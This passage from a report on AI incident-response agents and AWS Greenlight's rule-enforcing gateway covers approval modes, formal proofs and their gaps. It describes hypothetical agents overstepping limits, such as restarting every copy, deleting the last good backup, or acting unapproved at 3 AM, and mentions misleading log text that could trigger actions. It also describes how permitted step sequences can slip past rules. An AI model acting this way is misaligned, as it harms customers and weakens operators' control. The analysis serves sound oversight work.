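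These retries take time. STRATUS averaged about 14 minutes and 88 cents per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four minutes and 21 cents for the benchmark's own agent. The nine problems it solved took eight minutes on average, while the four it failed took 26. In production, a failure of that length would mean 26 minutes of unsuccessful changes to a service that was already failing, so an agent should probably call a person well before its last retry.

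The percentages are not very informative because they come from only 13 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to choose the best of five settings for the randomness of the model's output. That setting gave the 69.2%. With slightly more randomness, the success rate fell to 51.3%. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably need fewer attempts, but the problems with the three assumptions would remain because they concern the system around the model.

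### Six checks for a production change

STRATUS has some of the safeguards that a production change needs. Zhao and colleagues describe a fuller sequence of safeguards, shown in the table for a rollback of the payment release.

| Check | In the payment incident | In STRATUS |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The faulty version is still running, nobody else is changing the service, and the older version can read the newer one's data | The agent can read the state first, but has no lock on people or pipelines |
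| Preview | A dry run shows a change of version and nothing else | A dry run where Kubernetes offers one |
| Approval | An engineer agrees, or the company has approved this kind of rollback in advance | No person; fixed rules block some commands |
| Limited scope | One copy in ten gets the older version first | At most 20 commands, with no limit on the share of customers |
| Recovery test | Payments succeed, memory stops climbing and the queues empty | Alerts, user requests and component health |
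| Rollback | The newer version returns if the older one does worse | The undo agent restores the saved descriptions |

A preview can miss some mistakes. Kubernetes can check whether it would accept a change without making it, but it would probably accept an image name that the model had invented, because it only looks for the image when it starts the program. The preview is still useful to a person who has to approve the change, especially if it shows that a supposed rollback also alters something else.

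The recovery test has to measure what customers experience. In another AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program. Every pod was healthy, so a check of the pods alone would have passed, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS continued investigating, found the wrong program and replaced it. In the next test, none of the 120 requests failed.

The test also has to last long enough. In the hotel booking run, the software waited 15 seconds after the agent submitted its solution, then sent requests for ten seconds. Restarting the payment service would pass that test. Waiting as long as the cache took to fill would be safer, but it would make a rollback harder, because customers keep adding data and other engineers keep making changes. For slow faults like this one, it's better to test the mechanism directly. If memory is still climbing at the same rate ten minutes after the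 repair, the cause is still there, even if every payment succeeds.

### Twenty-two systems and one production outcome

Very few published systems go as far as STRATUS. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models and sorted them by level.

| Level | Systems |
|---|---|
| L1, advises | 14 |
| L2, investigates with read-only access | 6 |
| L3, changes the system after a person approves | 0 |
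| L4, makes permitted changes by itself | 2 |

The empty L3 row is surprising, because L3 is the obvious next step for a company that already trusts its assistant to investigate. The audit excludes products known only from marketing, and some commercial agents do have write access. But among systems with published tests, researchers have gone straight from read-only agents to agents that make changes without approval. None of these tests measured how often engineers approve a bad repair or reject a good one.

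The other L4 system is Nissist, from Microsoft and Peking University. An, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it around runbooks, which they describe as often unstructured and incomplete. Nissist automatically carries out the steps for which someone has already written an action and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer. STRATUS instead lets a model compose its own commands and relies on undo to deal with the bad ones.

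STRATUS has a detailed account of rollback but only benchmark evidence (E1). There is some evidence of how Nissist works with people, because twenty on-call engineers tried it on five incidents (E3), but that study did not analyse rollback.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a mapping study of reliability research, lists reported production results for three newer systems that are not in the audit. XiHe assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find a root cause by 25.8%. DualLane's developer reported 7.1% "agent-induced errors" after more than a year. If that is a share of the plans it executed, the agent caused an error in about one plan in 14. The mapping study cautions that every such report comes from the company that built the agent, and that nobody has independently replicated any of them.

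Zhao and colleagues found only one controlled production outcome (E4), and it came from Narya, an earlier system with no language model. Narya predicts failures in a cloud provider's machines and acts before they happen, to protect the virtual machines (simulated computers) that customers rent. It chooses from a small set of actions, and software measures the results. Its operators ran nine experiments in production, and the published comparison covers fifteen months.

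Narya could not have diagnosed or repaired the payment incident, but it repeats the same few actions, so its operators could compare them and find out which ones helped. A company has much less to compare when an agent composes a new repair for every incident. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority through many narrow permissions of this kind, and they recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Returning a service to its previous release would often qualify, if the older version can still read the data.

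## Devin Oncall and AWS Greenlight: commercial agents and the rules that limit them

The audit by Zhao and colleagues found only two systems that make changes by themselves, but it left out products known only from marketing. Some of those products now appear to make changes by themselves too. Devin Oncall, which Cognition launched on October 15, 2026, investigates alerts and can also repair the service. Rachleff and colleagues write that it handles thousands of production alerts a day for Cognition's customers.

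### Half of the incidents, end to end

Customers give Devin very different amounts of authority. At RV Tech, a joint venture of the carmakers Rivian and Volkswagen, Devin takes vehicle identifiers and times from customer reports, fetches the matching logs and analyzes them. Engineers review the analysis, so this is roughly L2. At the software company Reducto, Devin handles most engineering alerts first. It often fixes medium-severity problems, or writes and tests a code change, before it pages an engineer for review. At AngelList, an investment platform, Devin handled 50% of incidents from start to finish on its own. If that includes changes to production that nobody approved at the time, AngelList is using it at L4.

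A code change waiting for review has not yet affected any of Reducto's customers. But if Devin has already repaired the live service when it pages the engineer, the engineer can catch a mistake only after it has happened.

All these figures come from Cognition, and none of them counts harmful changes or changes that engineers later reversed. Suppose AngelList had 100 incidents and Devin handled 50, of which 30 were false alarms and 20 involved repairs. If two of those repairs were harmful, Devin's repairs would have an error rate of 10%, but the headline figure would still be 50%. It would also be 50% if some of the repairs were restarts that left a faulty release running.

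Rachleff and colleagues also report that Devin correctly identifies root causes 3.5 times as often as Sky, the assistant AngelList had built in-house. If both worked on the same incidents, Sky was right at most 29% of the time, since a higher rate would put Devin above 100%. The ratio doesn't establish how accurate Devin is, which could be 35% or 90%.

Reducto's technology chief says its engineers mostly don't get paged anymore. This could mean that the agent is fixing the problems, or that it is closing alerts it should have passed on. Counting the problems that customers noticed before any engineer did would help distinguish the two.

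In another, more encouraging example from Reducto, Devin needed no write access. It detected a worrying trend across several alerts and opened an incident explaining the problem. The company's production alerts fired much later, when failed requests had begun to climb.

Cognition's engineers have tried to keep the main agent from stopping at the first plausible cause by running a second agent alongside it. This reviewer reads the main agent's recent reasoning, tool calls and results, and looks for errors such as treating a correlation as a cause or dismissing telemetry that contradicts the diagnosis. In the payment incident, the main agent might blame the new release because it came shortly before the slowdown. The release is the cause, but the timing alone doesn't show it, so the reviewer should send the main agent to check the memory metric. The two agents could still share a blind spot,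 as could the three models that Kiro's agent consults.

Devin runs in the cloud, so a company has to set up its access in advance. An agent on an engineer's laptop usually uses the engineer's credentials, as Kiro reportedly did before the Cost Explorer outage. Separate access takes more work, but it lets the company give the agent fewer permissions than any of its engineers have.

### Investigation, approval and independent action

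Other companies sell similar agents, but their descriptions don't always make clear what an agent may do without human approval. AWS DevOps Agent entered public preview in December 2025 and became generally available in March 2026. The Executive Brief's *AWS turns agentic DevOps into continuous security and outage prevention* reports that AWS bills it as a tool that can resolve and prevent outages. That description would fit either an agent that rolls back a release by itself or one that gives an engineer a repair plan.

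Honeycomb (2026) introduced its own agents on November 3, some for individual engineers and some for whole teams, and says that they "act only within set limits". That phrase could describe an agent at any level from L2 to L4, because the limits might be a list of permitted queries, a required approval before each change, or a list of repairs that need no approval.

Teams can set Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent to review mode, where it proposes a change and waits for a person to approve it, or to autonomous mode, where it makes the change without waiting for approval. The same product can therefore be at L3 for one team and L4 for another.

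For any of these products, a buyer should find out which mode is the default, who can change it, and whether it applies to the whole agent or to each kind of action. The default matters because a team in a hurry will probably keep it. The buyer should also ask what happens when nobody answers a request for approval at 3 AM. The outage continues if the agent waits, but an agent that goes ahead after ten minutes is an L4 agent at night, even if the setting has a different name.

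AWS DevOps Agent now has its own MCP endpoint, according to The Executive Brief, so other tools can call it. Suppose a company's read-only assistant can send requests to a second agent that can restart services. The assistant's own account can't change anything, but a log entry that misled it could still lead to a restart. When assessing what the assistant can do, the company would have to include the permissions of every agent it can call and check whether the second agent asks a person before acting.

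### From a written rule to a blocked call

AWS announced Greenlight, a service for setting and enforcing rules on AI agents, as a preview on December 1, 2026. The company's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the case for it with some arithmetic, which Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports. If an agent makes an error in 0.1% of its steps and a task takes 1,000 steps, it succeeds only about 35% of the time. (The exact figure is nearer 37%, or 0.999^1000.)

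This assumes that a single error ruins the task, but STRATUS recovered from many of its errors by undoing them and retrying. A rule also stops only the errors that break it. If half of the agent's errors broke a rule and Greenlight blocked all of those, the error rate would fall to 0.05% and the success rate would rise to about 61%. The agent would still make an error that the rules permitted in the other 39% of tasks.

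Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how the service works:

1. Greenlight denies the agent access to all tools and network destinations by default, and the team decides which to allow.
2. The team selects material such as runbooks, security standards and records of past tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it.
3. Greenlight checks the rules with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, facts and assumptions. It flags rules that conflict and paths to resources that the agent should not reach.
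4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decides whether to accept it.
5. A gateway between the agent and its tools, or a sandbox around the agent, checks every tool call against the approved rules.

If a call breaks a rule, Greenlight blocks it before it runs. Millward (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that the rules are outside the agent, which can neither see nor change them. The rules therefore still apply when planted text in a log has misled the agent.

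Unlike an ordinary test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case included in the mathematical description. AWS has used automated reasoning for more than a decade, for example to determine whether a customer's stored files are open to the internet. The method suits that question because the answer depends entirely on access settings that AWS can read. Access settings do not record what has gone wrong in a system, which determines whether a restart is the right repair.

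A year before Greenlight, AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced controls that enforce rules outside the agent, and Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for the same purpose in April 2026. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), credits Greenlight with adding three things. Before the rules take effect, it checks every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. Its rules can depend on what has already happened during a task. It also finds permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

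### One restart at a time

Suppose a company writes the rule "the agent may restart the payment service one copy at a time". To make this formal, somebody has to decide exactly what to count. Let r be the number of copies that the agent is restarting at a given moment. The rule then becomes

r ≤ 1, now and in every future state

*What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) gives a similar example from TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. In the example, a set of traffic lights must never show more than one green.

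The gateway can enforce the rule by allowing a restart only when r = 0. In a simplified version of the proof, r starts at 0, rises to 1 when a permitted restart begins, and returns to 0 when it ends. No other permitted call changes r, so it can never reach 2, whatever the order of the agent's requests.

Suppose payments are slow again, but this time there is a real rush of customers. The agent finds the earlier incident in its archive, concludes that the cache has filled up, and decides to restart all five copies of the service. Each copy can handle 100 requests a second and takes 30 seconds to restart. Customers are sending 420 requests a second.

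| | No restart | All five at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the service can handle per second | 500 | 0 | 400 |
| Time with reduced capacity | None | 30 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Requests it can't serve, before counting retries | 0 | 12,600 | 3,000 |

The rule prevents about three quarters of the harm the agent could have done. But even though the agent obeys it throughout, 3,000 requests fail that would have succeeded if the agent had done nothing. The number would probably be higher in practice, because the checkout service's retries add to the load.

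The rule also doesn't limit the total. When the agent finds that payments are no faster, it may start again with the first copy, and the gateway will allow this. At 20 failed requests a second, 72,000 requests would fail in an hour.

A better rule would also cap the number of restarts per hour and require the remaining copies to be able to handle the current traffic:

(n − 1) × c ≥ load

where n is the number of running copies and c is what each can handle. Here 4 × 100 is less than 420, so the gateway would block the first restart. The agent would then do no harm, but the customers would still be waiting for somebody to add a sixth copy.

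Millward quotes an AWS director who promises "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". In this example, AWS could keep that promise with either version of the rule, because enforcement means only that the agent never breaks the rule.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof that r never reaches 2 depends on the restart tool reporting success only after the restarted copy is running. Many tools report success as soon as they have sent the command. If this one did, r would drop back to 0 while the first copy was still starting up, and the gateway would allow the next restart. The agent could then take down all five copies within a few seconds without making a forbidden call.

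AWS documents this kind of gap, according to Dickson. The analysis assumes that tools did what they reported, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The permission check covers only the gateway that the company names, and doesn't rule out the agent reaching another one. Some checks end without an answer. An engineer who restarts a copy by hand would cause the same trouble as in STRATUS, whose lock applied only to its own agents.

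A sequence of permitted steps can also do harm. Greenlight's search for dangerous combinations might catch an agent that can both read customer records and send messages outside the company. Other sequences are harder to find because they involve no forbidden access. Suppose an agent is allowed to back up the payment database and delete old backups to free up space. If a faulty release has damaged the data, the agent could back up the damaged version and then delete the last good backup.

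Software can find this sequence in advance only if somebody has told it what must not happen. As Wayne points out, a property has to exist before anyone can verify it. Here, a suitable rule would be that the company must always keep at least one backup from before the current release. Once a team has written that rule down, automated reasoning is a good way to search the possible sequences. If nobody has thought of the rule, a check of all the others could find no violations.

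### When the rule is wrong

A rule can also fail to express what its author meant. Dickson gives the example of a rule that covers one spelling of a value but not another. A team might forbid the agent to delete anything labeled "production", when an older part of the system is labeled "prod". The agent could then delete that part even though the gateway enforced the rule correctly.

Writing the rule the other way round, so that it allows deletion only where the label is "test", is safer. Anything with an unexpected label, including "prod", then cannot be deleted. This rule would still allow the deletion of a live database that somebody had labelled "test", but it fails safely in more cases. Pattern matching offers only limited help. AWS's *Limitations* explains that Cedar, the language for its existing gateway policies, can match text with simple wildcards but not with the more flexible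 patterns called regular expressions.

The source material can be wrong too. A model that drafts rules from runbooks could turn an outdated page, like the one in Amazon's wiki, into a permanent permission. According to Mzekandaba, Greenlight also infers rules from past agent behavior, to capture details nobody wrote down. If an agent has restarted the payment service every night for a month, the model might reasonably infer that nightly restarts are normal. An engineer has to approve the rule, but checking it against the records wouldn't reveal a problem.

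Dickson notes that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent with itself, but not that it is the right rulebook. Software proofs have the same limit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that AI has made proofs easier to produce, and that the hard part is now describing the system and stating what it should do.

Companies may find this harder than they expect, because much of what their engineers know is not written down. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the CBINEWS article, points out that security, legal and finance staff first have to agree on the rules, and that each rule must be precise enough for software to apply. A refund limit is easy to make precise, but instructions like "use good judgment with upset customers" or "restart the service only if it seems stuck" are not.

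### Fewer approvals

Most companies that worry about their agents have a person review important decisions, and the main argument for formal rules is that this works badly. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that many users think such review defeats the purpose of automation, because the agents are constantly waiting for people. The complaint is fair for an on-call team. If an agent needs approval for every restart, an engineer still has to wake up each time, even if the agent saves them some typing.

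Requiring approval for every action is also less safe than it looks, because people who approve constantly start to miss things. A rule needs review only when somebody writes or changes it, during office hours and with time to think, which is better than answering a prompt at 3 AM. But the rule then applies to thousands of actions, and so does any mistake in it, whereas a tired engineer who approves one bad restart may still refuse the next.

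Rules and approvals catch different mistakes. The restart rule can keep four copies running, but a person who looked at the number of customers might have realised that the service didn't need restarting. Rules work best for limits that apply whatever the diagnosis, such as never deleting the last backup. When the right action depends on the diagnosis, someone or something still has to check that the diagnosis is correct.

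Dickson advises companies to keep a person involved in any action that can't be undone until the rules have proved reliable. He also suggests giving each rule a named owner and running new rules in a log-only mode first, in which the software records what it would have blocked.

A log-only trial is better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. The log lists only the actions a rule would have blocked, so it would include a good rollback that the rule would have stopped, but not the five harmful restarts, which the rule permits. To find gaps of that kind, a team would also have to check whether the service got worse after any of the permitted actions.

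During an incident, the gateway may block the correct repair. Bellamkonda asks whether Greenlight allows an action that no rule covers, blocks it or passes it to a person. Denying access to unapproved tools answers part of this, but an agent can still send an unusual request to a permitted tool. For on-call work, it would make sense to block the action and page an engineer with the agent's evidence, so that a missing rule delays the repair by a few minutes instead of preventing it.

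Greenlight is too new for anyone to know how much it helps. Several of the companies that AWS lists are still planning or testing their use of it. Even if Greenlight enforced every rule, that would not show that outages had become shorter or rarer, so a company would still need to count the harmful and reversed changes that its agents make within the rules.

### Machines that move

A team can often undo a bad software change by restoring the previous version. Mistakes can be harder to undo in operational technology, the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a water plant or the switches in a power grid. For example, if an agent opens the wrong valve, closing it doesn't recover what has already flowed out.

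In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber agency and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is much more restrictive about language models than the companies selling on-call agents. It says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. It also says that AI can be useful in industry, but that people should remain responsible for safety, with oversight and a way for the plant to fail safely if the AI goes wrong.

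This advice would still allow an assistant to explain a pump alarm or search the pump's maintenance history. But operators may act on the explanation, as Amazon's engineer did with the advice from the wiki. A plant therefore needs protection that works even when both the assistant and the operator are wrong, such as a mechanical relief valve that opens when the pressure is too high.

Formal rules can be useful here too, but relying on their assumptions is more dangerous. A rule that the agent may open a valve only below a certain pressure depends on an accurate pressure sensor. If the sensor is stuck at a low reading, the gateway will allow the action even when the actual pressure is above the limit, and the proof will still be valid.
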